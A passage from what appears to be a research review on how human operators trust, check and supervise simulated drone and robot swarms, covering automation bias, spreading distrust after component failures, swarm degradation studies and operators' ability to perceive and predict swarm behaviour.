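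Participants requested a sharper picture for 47% of their classifications. They accepted 37 decoys, six of them after such a request, and dismissed 49 casualties, 31 of them after a request. These errors show that a person can check carefully and still reach the wrong answer. They don't show that the sharper picture misled participants, who probably requested it for the hardest cases.

None of these mistakes is a clear case of automation bias. The drones reported possible casualties and left the judgement to the participant, who had no firm verdict to accept. The study shows how well people judge a swarm's evidence without advice, which helps researchers interpret experiments where the swarm makes recommendations. If a person would mistake four decoys in ten for casualties without advice, a researcher can't blame the advice for all the mistakes that person makes with it.

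The group with access to sharper pictures also trusted the swarm more (2.53 compared with 2.18 on the questionnaire's scale) and reported a higher workload. As with transparency-based trust, higher trust was associated with fewer accepted mistakes. People may trust a system more when it gives them a way to check it, so a high trust score isn't in itself a warning sign.

Task density made no significant difference to trust or workload. Participants had eight minutes for each mission, with eight targets in the low-density missions and 12 in the high-density ones. They classified an average of only 4.5 targets in the low-density missions and 7 in the high-density ones, so they may have spent much of the time waiting for drones to find something. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when reports arrive faster than a person can check them.

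### Trust in newer experiments

More recent work has concentrated on modelling trust and workload. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025), 51 people supervised a ring of simulated robots that searched for 30 survivors in a square region 50 kilometres across. Participants changed the ring's radius with a slider and also had another task to do. A wide ring moved faster, but a narrow one was better at confirming survivors because the system's confidence rose when more than one robot came within two kilometres of the same person.

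The researchers used the data to build a model that predicts trust from its previous level and the swarm's latest performance. In its simplest form, for most of the range of trust, the model is

next trust = A × current trust + B × performance + a term for the environment

with one set of values when performance is below a threshold and another when it is at or above it. This lets trust fall quickly after poor performance and recover slowly after good performance, which a single set of values can't reproduce.

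Williams and colleagues hope that such a model could track a supervisor's trust without frequent questionnaires. If trust predicts reliance, as the mediation experiment suggests, the model could also help to identify when an operator is likely to accept the next recommendation, though it can't establish whether accepting would be a mistake. Choosing a radius is also a different task from judging a report. A supervisor who keeps the ring wide might trust the swarm too much, or might reasonably want to cover more ground before the fuel runs out.

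Hunt and colleagues did not test responses to wrong reports in their 2026 experiments, so the 2020 experiments remain the most direct evidence on how people respond to a swarm's mistaken recommendations.

### Reconciling the results on transparency

The two research groups' recommendations conflict less than their conclusions do. Hussein and colleagues recommend transparent displays for people who share decisions with a swarm, while Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend limiting explanations to what the pilot needs for an immediate decision. A display can satisfy both by showing only the most useful piece of evidence. In the convoy study, too, a short reason helped people reject bad routes, but adding the age of the information did not help further.

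How easily people can check an explanation probably matters more than how long it is. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about language models that look for weaknesses in software, summarises research on people which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. An explanation that points to a clear picture of a boulder lets the operator quickly reject the report. One that consists only of the words "person detected" beside a blurred video gives the operator another reason to believe the report but no better way to check it. The false sighting in the recorded missions resembles the second case, while the sharper pictures in the park search made checking easier.

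Which details are useful may also depend on the size of the swarm. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (2020) compared two displays for operators who helped four groups of 200 simulated robots choose among options. A display that summarised each group led to better performance than one that showed every robot, and reduced the differences between operators. But Abioye and colleagues describe earlier work in which people preferred a summary for large swarms and urgent tasks, and a view of individual drones for finding errors. The display that makes a swarm easiest to direct may therefore hide the evidence an operator needs to reject one of its reports.

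Other researchers have tested explanations more directly. In *CE-MRS* (2024), participants looked for errors in plans for four robots, including two fire engines and an ambulance, and could use explanations to help correct them. Two of the six scenarios contained no errors, so the study could also show whether people became suspicious of sound plans. But participants knew they were meant to find errors, so the design tests whether explanations help people who are already checking, not whether they prompt anyone to check. Andersen and Michaelsen, in *Explainable Alerts for Drone Swarm-based Search and Rescue*, varied the detail in alerts for eight people involved with the Danish emergency services. These participants were closer to real operators, but eight people are too few to detect anything except a large effect.

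The choice of participants could explain part of the disagreement. According to the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies of explained AI decisions found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias or none. Workers who earned $2 for watching a recording had little reason to study it closely, so their results may exaggerate how readily a working operator would accept a mistake. Motivation and knowledge may not be the whole explanation, because five experts also believed the false sighting. However, their expertise was in drones rather than rescue, and no team would go to the wrong place because of their answers.

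## How do operators respond when some of the robots fail?

Suppose the operator on the hillside opens the picture from the stream, sees the boulder and dismisses the report. One of the 40 drones has made a mistake, and the operator has to decide how far to trust the other 39. Opening every picture may take more time than the operator has, but carrying on as before may let a faulty drone send more false reports.

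In laboratory tasks with a few gauges or drones, people who see one component fail usually trust the others less too, though thirteen fighter pilots in a realistic simulator did not. In experiments with true swarms, people have mostly rated a swarm lower when it lost more of its robots, but there is little sign that they supervised it differently.

### From one bad gauge to the whole panel

A driver whose adaptive cruise control fails may lose trust in the cruise control alone, or in the car's other automated systems too. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, 2022) uses this example to distinguish component-specific trust, in which people judge each part by its own record, from system-wide trust, in which one part's failure lowers trust in the rest. Researchers also call the system-wide pattern the pull-down effect or the contagion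 effect.

Keller and Rice tested whether people trust a set of automated aids as a whole or each aid separately in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). According to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016), participants flew a simulated unmanned aircraft while checking two gauges for errors. Each gauge had an automated aid that was 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and participants could agree with it or ignore it. An unreliable aid on one gauge lowered trust in a reliable aid on the other. *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, also by Keller and Rice, describes the same set-up, or a very similar one, with 36 participants.

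With two gauges, one bad aid is half the system, so people might reasonably have seen the whole system as poor. Later experiments used more gauges, which made the bad aid a smaller part of the system. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four gauges with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information about the aids and feedback on performance helped participants do better overall, but their rates of agreement with each aid still showed largely system-wide trust. Rice and colleagues also describe an experiment with eight gauges, in which a single aid that was 70% reliable was enough to produce the effect.

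In the eight-gauge experiment, false alarms lowered trust in the other aids more than misses did. This is probably because a false alarm interrupts people, whereas they may never learn of a miss. If the same holds for swarms, the false alarm about the boulder by the stream would make the operator warier of all forty drones, while a drone that flew over the walker without reporting him might not affect the operator's trust.

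Rice and colleagues also found the effect in people who only imagined a failure. They asked 94 people online to picture a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or the same flight without the mistake, and to rate their trust in five devices on the aircraft. People who pictured the mistake lost trust in the masks and also in other devices, including the autopilot, the landing gear and the seat-back video screen. A second study, with 120 people and a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full, found the same pattern. People who said they felt more negative when automation failed lost more trust in the devices that had not failed. Age, income and experience with automation did not predict the loss. These ratings are responses to a story and do not measure how people would check a real device.

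#### When distrust ought to spread

It may be reasonable for a passenger who sees faulty oxygen masks to trust the landing gear less, because an airline that maintains its masks badly may maintain its landing gear badly too. The same reasoning is stronger for a swarm, because its robots often run identical software and so may share the same fault.

Suppose the operator thinks there is a 10% chance that the drones' shared software is faulty. If it is, each drone will be wrong in 30% of its reports. If it isn't, each will be wrong in 1%. One drone then sends a false report. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the software is faulty becomes

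(0.1 × 0.3)/(0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.77

After the mistake, the operator should expect the other 39 drones to be wrong in about 23% of their reports, up from 4%. An operator who trusted each drone based only on its own record would miss this increase.

The wider distrust should fade if the other drones keep reporting correctly. After ten correct reports from them, the probability of a shared fault falls to about 9%, and their expected error rate returns to roughly 4%. System-wide trust is therefore a bias only when it outlasts such evidence, or when people already know that the other components are sound. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why participants in an experiment must have had a chance to learn that the remaining robots were reliable before researchers can call the spread of distrust an error.

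### One inaccurate drone among four

Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, studied this question with robots instead of gauges. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, a final report to the US Air Force, describes what is apparently the same experiment in more detail.

The 161 participants, all students, each supervised a small team of four simulated drones that flew to their targets without help. At each target, software labelled a vehicle as enemy or friendly. The student could look at a photograph of the vehicle for up to 2.5 seconds before deciding, or accept the label without looking. Some students had four drones that were always right, while others had three that were always right and one that was right 70% of the time. In each group, some students learned every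 drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after each response, while the rest got neither.

Walliser and colleagues found that when one drone was inaccurate and students had the performance information, the students looked at photographs more often and for longer, made less accurate decisions, and rated the other drones as less trustworthy, although those drones were always right. Distrusting the other drones was plainly a mistake, because the experimenters had told the students how accurate each drone was.

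Shaw describes the effect of the information more favourably. He reports that students who had it better matched their trust to each drone's reliability, though this didn't lead to better decisions. Students without it gave all four drones fairly similar trust ratings and checked their photographs about equally.

The two accounts may rest on different comparisons. Students who know that all four drones are perfect have every reason to trust them completely. Informed students with one bad drone could trust the three good ones less than that group does, but still more than they trust the bad one. Their trust would then be partly system-wide and partly component-specific, and both accounts would be accurate.

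Students checked a label by opening the photograph, so this is one of the few experiments in the field to measure checking as well as trust. A failure made the informed students check more, which made them less complacent. But the extra checks weren't worthwhile. If the four drones had equal numbers of targets, anyone who accepted every label without looking would have been right 92.5% of the time. Three of the drones were perfect, so checking their labels could only introduce mistakes. The best strategy was to accept those labels and check only the fourth drone's, but only the informed students could have known this from the start.

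The students without information checked the drone that was wrong three times in ten about as often as the drones that were never wrong, which was less than its error rate warranted. They may not have worked out which drone was at fault, since nobody told them when a label was false and they had only 2.5 seconds to study each photograph. Or they may have treated the four drones as one system.

Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, a master's thesis from Old Dominion University, found the effect again with two drones. Participants monitored the drones navigating to their goals while managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. Jackson compared an unreliable drone that was right 60% of the time with one that was right 90% of the time, and also compared false alarms with misses. The drone that was right 60% of the time made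 participants trust and use a perfectly reliable drone less.

Keller and Rice's participants had also flown an aircraft while they watched their gauges, although Jackson presents the multitasking environment as new. The thesis's more useful addition was to measure what people did with the drones as well as how they rated them. But as with the two gauges, the bad drone was half of the system, so we can infer little from the result about one bad drone in forty.

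Trust and use don't always change together. Lopez found that distrust of one failing component spread to the others when all the components spoke with the same voice, but not when each had its own voice. The number of voices did not affect how people used the components.

### Taking over when more is at stake

Shaw's report also describes an experiment on how stakes affect an operator's willingness to leave a machine alone. Thirty people each controlled four drones in a simulated air battle, while an automated partner controlled four more in the neighbouring zone. They had to stop enemies from reaching a no-fly area during a seven-minute scenario. Each person started with $50 and would lose $10 in the low-risk group, or $40 in the high-risk group, if their score fell below a set level.

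People with more to lose intervened more often in the partner's zone, and fewer enemies got through, but they did not score significantly higher. Shaw concludes that people may rely too little on automation when the stakes are high and so give themselves unnecessary work.

The scoring rules make it possible to work out when an intervention was worthwhile. If the partner destroyed one of the more dangerous enemies in its own zone, the participant gained 50 points. If the participant destroyed it there instead, the gain was only 30. If the enemy got through, the participant lost 30. Let q be the probability that the partner would have destroyed it. Leaving the enemy to the partner is worth on average

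50q − 30(1 − q) = 80q − 30 points

and a successful intervention is worth 30. The two are equal when q is 0.75. The less dangerous enemies carried half as many points, so the threshold is the same for them. A participant trying to maximise their average score should therefore have intervened only if the partner missed more than a quarter of the enemies, and only if their own zone was safe in the meantime.

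Shaw reports that more enemies got through in the partner's zone than in the participant's, but not how many the partner would have stopped unaided, so the extra interventions may have been excessive or well judged. People could let fewer enemies through without scoring higher because they lost 10 or 20 points for each unnecessary intervention. Wanting to avoid losing $40 can also justify a more cautious strategy, because participants with that aim should maximise their chance of staying above the set level rather than their average score.

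### Fighter pilots and a lagging drone

Most evidence for system-wide trust comes from students and online volunteers, but Lyons, Mator and colleagues tested it with military pilots. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024), an article on the news site PsyPost, reports their results. *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a set of slides Mator and Piper prepared while the team was still collecting data, describes the design.

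Thirteen active and retired fighter pilots, with experience on aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35, each flew six missions in an immersive cockpit simulator, accompanied by four uncrewed aircraft. In four of the missions, one uncrewed aircraft erred by lagging behind in the formation before correcting itself. In the other two, all four worked perfectly. The pilots had to report any unusual behaviour and, at the end of each mission, choose one uncrewed aircraft to strike an important ground target. Afterwards they said which aircraft, if any, had erred, how serious the error was and how far they would rely on each one.

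When one of the four aircraft made an error, pilots' trust in the other three did not fall significantly. The pilots distinguished between the reliable and unreliable aircraft, as component-specific trust predicts, and found the unreliable one more mentally demanding. In some missions all four aircraft were the same type, while in others two were called SNAKE and two LION, but the difference in types had no significant effect. Lyons told Dolan that the scenario may not have given pilots enough reason to care about the types.

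Several differences from the student experiments could explain the result, including the pilots' expertise and the type of error. An aircraft that briefly falls behind and then recovers is less alarming than one that labels friendly vehicles as enemies. A lag in formation also visibly affects only one aircraft, while a wrong label might suggest faulty software in all of them. With 13 pilots, the study could also have missed a modest fall in trust. Lyons stressed the small sample and the need to repeat the study elsewhere.

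A pilot's choice of aircraft for the strike can show that the pilot trusted the faulty aircraft least, but not whether trust in the others had fallen. Even a pilot who had lost trust in all four had to pick one, and would sensibly pick one that had not lagged. Evidence of a wider loss of trust has to come from the ratings.

For complacency, the most interesting figure would be how often pilots noticed an error unaided, but Dolan's article doesn't report it. There were 52 errors, four per pilot, which is enough for a rough estimate of that rate. Pilots had 20 seconds to report each error before an air battle manager told them about it over the headset. This prompt ensured that every pilot knew of every error before giving ratings, which suits a study of whether distrust spreads, but it also gave pilots information that a supervisor working alone might never receive.

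Component-specific trust depended on operators knowing which aircraft had failed, and the procedure ensured that they knew. An operator who misses a fault can't reduce their trust in the faulty robot in response, even if they are good at judging each robot separately.

### Swarms that lose some of their robots

In a gauge panel or a team of four drones, each component has its own place on the screen. Participants in swarm experiments instead see a large group in motion, and researchers ask them about the group as a whole. Capiola, Hamdan and others have run the main series of experiments on asset degradation, the loss or malfunction of some of a swarm's robots during a task.

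In a first study in 2020, participants watched recordings of swarms foraging for targets while different proportions of the robots failed, then rated how willing they would be to rely on each swarm in a future task. They were more willing when 5% or 15% of the robots had failed than when 20% or 50% had. But the participants had no control over the swarm and nothing to gain or lose from its performance.

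*Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions*, a 2021 paper by Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 23 people recruited from the general public each supervised a simulated swarm of 256 robots in six three-minute trials. One minute into each trial, between 5% and 50% of the robots (about 13 to 128) failed. After that, the participant could change the swarm's heading once, at any time. Each trial had 50 targets, and participants earned 10 cents for each one the swarm collected, on top of $20 an hour.

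After each trial, participants rated the swarm's trustworthiness and their intention to rely on it, both on scales from 1 to 5. The researchers also measured how long participants waited after the failure before changing the heading.

| Robots that failed | Trustworthiness | Intended reliance | Average delay in seconds (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.67 | 3.60 | 33.3 (43.3) |
| 10% | 3.36 | 3.39 | 19.1 (32.8) |
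| 15% | 3.27 | 3.13 | 25.0 (38.8) |
| 20% | 3.41 | 3.37 | 26.0 (39.2) |
| 25% | 3.12 | 3.05 | 28.5 (35.2) |
| 50% | 3.09 | 3.22 | 14.2 (16.1) |

As more robots failed, ratings tended to fall and delays tended to shorten, but none of the three effects was statistically significant. The pandemic had cut recruitment short, and Hamdan and colleagues acknowledge that the study had too few participants to detect effects of the size they observed. The result therefore contradicts the 2020 experiment only weakly. But it suggests that losing even half a swarm doesn't dramatically change how people rate it, at least when they can steer it themselves.

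The participants' steering also made the trials less alike. A new heading spreads from neighbour to neighbour, so the swarm's later movements depended on when each person gave the command. Two people whose swarms lost the same number of robots might have seen them moving quite differently by the end.

#### What the delay could mean

The delay, the experiment's only measure of behaviour, barely correlated with people's ratings. Its average correlation was −0.01 with trustworthiness and −0.10 with intended reliance, while the two ratings correlated with each other at 0.35. A modest link between trust and delay could still exist, because a correlation based on 23 people in one trial is uncertain by roughly 0.4 in either direction, and averaging over six trials by the same people reduces that uncertainty by an unknown amount.

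Hamdan and colleagues had expected that people who trusted the swarm to finish the job would wait longer before changing its heading when robots failed, while those who had lost confidence in it would step in at once. But trust could also lead a participant to act sooner. Someone who is confident that the swarm will obey might immediately redirect it towards a promising area to earn more money. If some people in the sample behaved in each way, the two tendencies would cancel out and leave a correlation near zero between trust and waiting time.

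Waiting could also be good judgement in someone who doesn't trust the swarm at all. A disturbed swarm may need time to settle before the next command, which is an example of neglect benevolence. The experiment also allowed participants only one command per trial, so if they used it early, they couldn't correct a worse problem later. A sceptic who expected the swarm to go astray would have had good reason to save the command.

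A long delay could also be due to inattention. That is less likely in this experiment than on a real mission, because a panel on the screen showed participants that robots had failed and when they could intervene. Participants may still not have looked at the panel or known how serious the loss was. *Is something amiss?* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people detect and estimate such losses in recordings of flocking swarms. *Detecting Swarm Degradation* (2023), a replication led by Capiola, confirmed that people do both badly. An operator who knows that robots have failed but can't tell whether it was 13 or 128 has little basis for deciding how quickly to act.

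The delays suggest that people behaved very differently from one another. The standard deviation is larger than the average in every row of the table. Since a delay can't be negative, many must have been short and a few very long. The longest delays may have come from the participants who were most trusting, most patient or least attentive, but it's impossible to tell which from the averages.

Other measures of behaviour are more clearly connected with trust. In *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*, Nam and others compared swarms that people steered by hand, swarms that steered themselves, and swarms that switched between the two when performance declined. They found that operators changed the swarm's degree of autonomy when their trust in it was low. These changes are easier to interpret than the time before a single change of heading, but they don't show whether the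 operator had checked anything first.

#### Swarms that collected the most targets

According to a note in *Is something amiss?*, the swarms with the highest proportion of failed robots in the foraging recordings, evidently those from 2020, had collected the most targets, yet participants were least willing to rely on them in future. The participants knew that the swarm's purpose was to collect targets, so the researchers concluded that seeing failed robots had influenced their trust.

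This may not be poor calibration, though it looks like it, because the question was about future tasks. A swarm that has lost half its robots can do well once because the targets happen to lie in its path. Someone who expects it to do worse next time may be making a better forecast than someone who looks only at the score. To call the rating wrong, researchers would need to know how such swarms perform on average over many missions.

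The mismatch also made the 2020 result hard to interpret, because the number of failed robots and the number of targets varied together. Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, addressed this in an online study by controlling for performance. In its simplest form, such an analysis fits an equation like

intended reliance = a + b × share of robots failed + c × targets collected

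so that b describes the difference between swarms that collected the same number of targets but lost different numbers of robots. The team found a negative relationship, which means that people were less willing to rely on the more damaged swarm even when it had performed equally well. As degradation increased, participants also rated the swarm as less cohesive, worse at avoiding obstacles and collecting targets, and less efficient at exploring the terrain.

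Capiola and colleagues interpret the results, particularly the lower ratings for collecting targets and exploring, as support for system-wide trust, but that interpretation is open to question. In the gauge experiments, people rated or used the working component separately, so the researchers could see distrust spread to it. In the swarm experiments, people rated one group that contained both working and failed robots. Someone with purely component-specific trust would also rate that group lower. If half the robots have failed and the participant trusts every remaining robot completely, their average trust per robot has still fallen by half.

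Researchers could test directly whether operators distrust the robots that still work. Participants would choose between the 128 robots left after half of a swarm was disabled and a fresh swarm of 128 that had collected targets at the same rate. If they preferred the fresh swarm, distrust would have spread from the failed robots to the working ones. That preference might still be sensible if whatever disabled the first half could also disable the rest.

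None of the experiments in this series measured complacency. The foraging experiments show how people rate a swarm after it loses robots and, in one case, when they intervene. The flocking experiments tested whether people can detect a loss, but participants were told to look for one in 30-second recordings. The experiments don't show whether people check the surviving robots more carefully after a loss, or whether they would keep watching for losses during a long mission with other work to do.

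### Can a reliable majority hide one faulty robot?

Researchers studying system-wide trust have mostly asked whether a bad component makes good ones look worse. For complacency in swarms, it may matter more whether good components make a bad one look better. If an operator judges every drone by the group's average, a drone that is right 70% of the time appears 92.5% reliable among three perfect drones and 99.25% reliable among 39. This habit makes people too suspicious of good drones in a small team, but it could also make them too trusting of a bad drone in a large swarm.

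Limited time adds to the problem. Suppose each drone sends ten reports, the faulty one is wrong in three of them, and the operator can open 40 pictures. With four drones, that is enough to check everything. With forty drones, it covers one report in ten. If the operator chooses the pictures at random, the chance of seeing even one of the three mistakes is

1 − 0.9³ = 0.27

Seeing two or more mistakes would point to one particular drone, but the chance of that is about 3%. An operator who sees one mistake has also seen 39 good reports, and might reasonably conclude that the swarm is wrong about once in forty. Someone who knew which drone was faulty could catch all three mistakes by opening ten pictures.

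No experiment appears to have directly tested whether a faulty robot becomes harder to find as the number of reliable robots around it grows. Such a test would vary that number, keep one robot persistently faulty, and measure how long people took to find it. The closest evidence comes from the students in Shaw's account who had no performance information, and who checked the inaccurate drone no more than the others. But they always had four drones, so their results can't show the effect of adding reliable ones. The eight-gauge experiment had a larger majority of good devices, but it was designed to study how the bad gauge affected trust in the good ones.

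*Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of robots. Participants watched three or six simulated robots follow planned routes on a map and corrected any that strayed. In half the conditions, a warning also appeared in a list beside the map. Another robot strayed every five seconds regardless of team size, so each robot strayed about every 15 seconds on average in the smaller team and every 30 seconds in the larger one. People were more likely to look at explicit warnings, and the difficulty of the task affected how willing they were to let the robots act alone. But any robot could stray, so there was no reliable majority and no single faulty robot to find. With errors this frequent, participants also had little opportunity to become complacent.

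A faulty robot in a true swarm may not remain the odd one out. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Trust-Aware Behavior Reflection for Robot Swarm Self-Healing*, point out that faulty robots in a decentralised swarm share incorrect information with the others, which can break the swarm apart or send it in the wrong direction. The rule from Walker and colleagues' simulation, by which each robot averages its heading with its neighbours' every two seconds, makes it possible to estimate how quickly this could happen. Suppose that forty robots are all in contact and that 39 of them are heading the right way. The last one has a stuck heading and never changes it. At each step, the difference between the healthy robots' heading and the stuck one shrinks to

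39/40 of its previous size

It halves in about 55 seconds. After five minutes without a new command, about 2% remains, and the whole swarm is following the faulty robot.

During the first few seconds, an operator could find the fault by looking for the robot whose heading differed from its neighbours' headings. Five minutes later, all forty robots would have the same heading, so the operator could detect the fault only by comparing that heading with the one they had ordered.

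## Can people see that a swarm is going wrong?

An operator can miss a swarm's failure by not looking, or by looking and not recognising it. Only the first can be complacency. Let L be the share of failures that the operator looks at while they last, and R the share of those that the operator recognises. The share caught is then

L × R

An operator who looks at 90% of failures and recognises 40% of those catches 36%, the same share as an operator who looks at 40% and recognises 90% of those. The first needs a better display and the second needs to check more often, but an investigator who only counts missed failures can't tell them apart.

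Researchers can estimate R by having people do nothing but watch. R was high in the 1993 flight-simulator experiment, where people who only watched the gauges caught failures very efficiently.

R may be much lower for a swarm. A fault may lie in how the robots are arranged, so no single point on the screen shows it. It may take minutes to spread, so an operator who looks early may see no sign of it. If neighbours cover for a broken robot, the search results stay normal while it fails. In all three cases, an eye tracker would record that the operator looked at the swarm, whether or not the fault was visible.

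### Naming a behaviour amid noise

In *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016) tested whether people can recognize a swarm's behavior when many of its robots are not taking part in it. Walker's 2017 dissertation, *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, gives the details. Seventy-two people recruited online watched 24 videos, each up to 20 seconds long, of 2,048 simulated robots. In 18 of the videos, some of the robots gathered at a point (rendezvous), flocked or dispersed, while the rest moved at random. In the other six, all the robots moved at random.

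The share of random robots started at 50% for each behaviour. It rose halfway to 100% after a right answer and fell after a wrong one. On average, people could still name the behaviour correctly with up to 85% of the robots random, which left only about 300 following the rule. Rendezvous was the easiest to recognise. People who watched longer did better with flocking, probably because a flock takes time to settle into a common direction.

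This result is impressive, but it is not entirely reassuring for operators who have to spot failures. If 300 robots are enough to make a swarm look like a flock, the other 1,750 can stop cooperating and the operator would still call it a flock. Participants may well have noticed that many robots were moving at random, but they were asked only to name the behaviour, not to judge how well the swarm was performing it.

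People recognised purely random movement less often than any of the three behaviours, so they sometimes saw a pattern where there was none. The comparison is a little unfair because some of the videos with a behaviour were easy, with half the robots following the rule. Participants also knew that most videos contained a behaviour and may have guessed one when unsure. But real operators also expect the swarm to show a behaviour, probably more strongly than the participants did.

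Several participants said they had unfocused their eyes to take in the overall pattern, which helps in recognising a flock but is a poor way to find one robot that has left it.

### Predicting where the swarm will be

To notice that a swarm is off course, an operator needs some idea of where it should be. Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016) studied this ability in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*, and the dissertation again reports the full experiment. Twenty-six people watched 256 robots for 30 seconds at a time and drew an outline on a touch screen to show where the swarm would end up, redrawing it as often as they liked. Each prediction's score was the area of overlap between the drawn and actual outlines, divided by the total area the two covered.

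| Behaviour | All predictions | Predictions made in the first 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersal | 65.8% | 63.1% |
| Rendezvous | 43.1% | 34.4% |
| Flocking | 40.0% | 25.4% |

If the two outlines are the same size, a score of 25.4% means that the drawn one covers about 41% of the area where the flock ends up. Even though the robots were working properly, more than half of the flock's final area typically lay outside the place people had predicted at most half a minute earlier. When people's predictions are this inaccurate, a flock that has gone wrong will not stand out from what they expected.

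Rendezvous was the easiest behaviour to recognise but far from the easiest to predict, so an operator who can name what a swarm is doing may still not know where it is going. Walker cautions that the score favours large swarms, because a slip of the finger lowers it less when the outline is big. This may explain part of dispersal's lead. The participants were also new to the task and might predict better with practice.

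People may misjudge even a swarm's present position. *Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion* reports that the apparent heading of a static group of triangles biased people's judgements of the group's centre.

*Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response* (2020) comes closer to measuring fault detection. Participants judged whether faulty robots were affecting a swarm in three successive scenarios, and were right 55%, 96% and 89% of the time. If faults were present half the time, 55% is barely better than guessing. The researchers explain that a swarm's condition is hard to judge early in a series of tasks and becomes clearer as the swarm responds to events. Participants may also have learned what a fault looked like. If the researchers are right, an operator who checks early is unlikely to notice a fault even if there is one.

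### A tidy swarm and a successful one

Nam, Walker and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Predicting Trust in Human Control of Swarms via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people base their decisions on a swarm's physical characteristics instead of its performance, because they can't clearly perceive how well it is performing. The team's 2018 paper reports that trust ratings in that search task most closely followed how aligned the robots' headings were and how sparse the swarm was.

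The screen in these experiments showed how many targets the swarm had found. But a count of 40 means little to an operator who doesn't know how many a properly working swarm would have found by then. The operator can, however, see at once whether the robots are moving together.

In an experiment in Walker's dissertation, twenty-two people steered 32 robots through a simulated area to find hidden targets. During one five-minute trial, the robots' tendency to align with one another fell by 40% at five unannounced moments. Participants reported about the same trust in that trial as in an earlier one without failures, and found about as many targets. Across the experiment, the spread of the robots' headings accounted for about 19% of the variation in trust, while the number of targets found accounted for less than 5%.

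Participants may not have noticed the failures, or may have noticed them and seen that they did little harm. The trial with failures always came after the one without, so practice could also have hidden a drop in performance. Asking participants afterwards whether anything had gone wrong would have helped separate these explanations.

An operator who relies on alignment to judge a swarm will be slow to suspect one that is well aligned but doing the wrong thing. Alignment is still reasonable to watch, because a poorly aligned swarm may be about to break up.

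### Steering a swarm and watching one

*Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots* (2018) bears on whether operators see more when steering a swarm or when only watching it. It compared manual, mixed and autonomous control in the same kind of 32-robot search, with 20 participants. In the autonomous condition, a search algorithm chose the swarm's headings and participants could not intervene. Participants updated a trust rating at least every 30 seconds.

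| Average | Manual | Mixed | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, out of 100 | 74.3 | 66.4 | 55.6 |
| Trust during the task, from −10 to +10 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Correlation between trust and current performance | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.14 |

People trusted the swarm most when they steered it, but their trust then was almost unrelated to its current performance. Trust followed performance slightly better among people who only monitored the swarm. In the mixed condition, the correlation between trust and performance was 0.27 while the algorithm was in control and 0.12 (not significant) while the participant was.

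Nam and his co-authors conclude that passive monitors had better situation awareness, perhaps because a lower workload left them free to watch. They note that this contradicts earlier work, in which more automation reduced people's awareness of their surroundings. The evidence is weak, because a correlation of 0.14 accounts for about 2% of the variation in trust, and even 0.27 for only about 7%.

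Operators' trust can also stop tracking the swarm's performance even when they know how well it is doing. Someone who has steered the swarm into an empty area may see that it is finding nothing but blame their own choice of heading, whereas a passive monitor can blame only the swarm. Each trial lasted five minutes, which is too short to show whether passive monitors would still be watching after an hour.

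The researchers attribute the low trust in the autonomous swarm to participants' dislike of being shut out of decisions. But the algorithm also found fewer targets and left the robots less aligned, and either could have lowered trust. The mixed condition favours the researchers' explanation, because participants there could always take over, and their trust was about the same whether they or the algorithm was in control.

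Two conditions allowed participants to correct the swarm. With manual control, they tended to do so when its headings were more varied and it covered a smaller area. In the mixed condition, this pattern was reversed. These results may not be reliable, because the tests treated more than a million records, taken 60 times a second from 20 people, as independent observations.

In the mixed condition, a separate program recommended a change of control when the swarm was finding few targets. Participants followed the recommendation 99% of the time and almost never changed control without one. But the program made the change itself if a participant did nothing for ten seconds. It made an average of 5.05 changes compared with the participants' 6.5, so the 99% presumably includes forced changes that participants left in place, and may overstate how much they relied on the program. The researchers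 also didn't count failures that participants missed, so the figure can't establish complacency.

Nam, Walker and colleagues (2020) extended this work in *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms*. They built a model of trust for each condition from the swarm's physical characteristics. Compared with an existing model, these models reduced the error in predicting trust by up to 39.6% with manual control, 36.5% with mixed control and 28.8% with an autonomous swarm. Appearance therefore seems to help explain passive monitors' trust too, although their trust followed performance a little more closely.

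### Every robot or a summary

A display that shows every robot leaves the operator to work out what the group is doing, so an alternative is to show only a summary of the group. Walker compared the two approaches in the prediction experiment. One display showed each robot's position and heading. Another replaced the robots with a centre mark, an ellipse around the whole swarm and a smaller ellipse around the middle half. People predicted about equally well with both, scoring 50.5% and 51.2% respectively. They did worse with two other displays that showed only a few selected robots, scoring 45.5% and 46.9%.

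When 21 people steered a flock past obstacles, the summary again worked as well as the full display for reaching the goal and judging the swarm's position. The full display was better for judging the swarm's heading, which the summary did not show. Participants' preferences did not match their performance, so asking operators which display they prefer is a poor way to find out which one works better.

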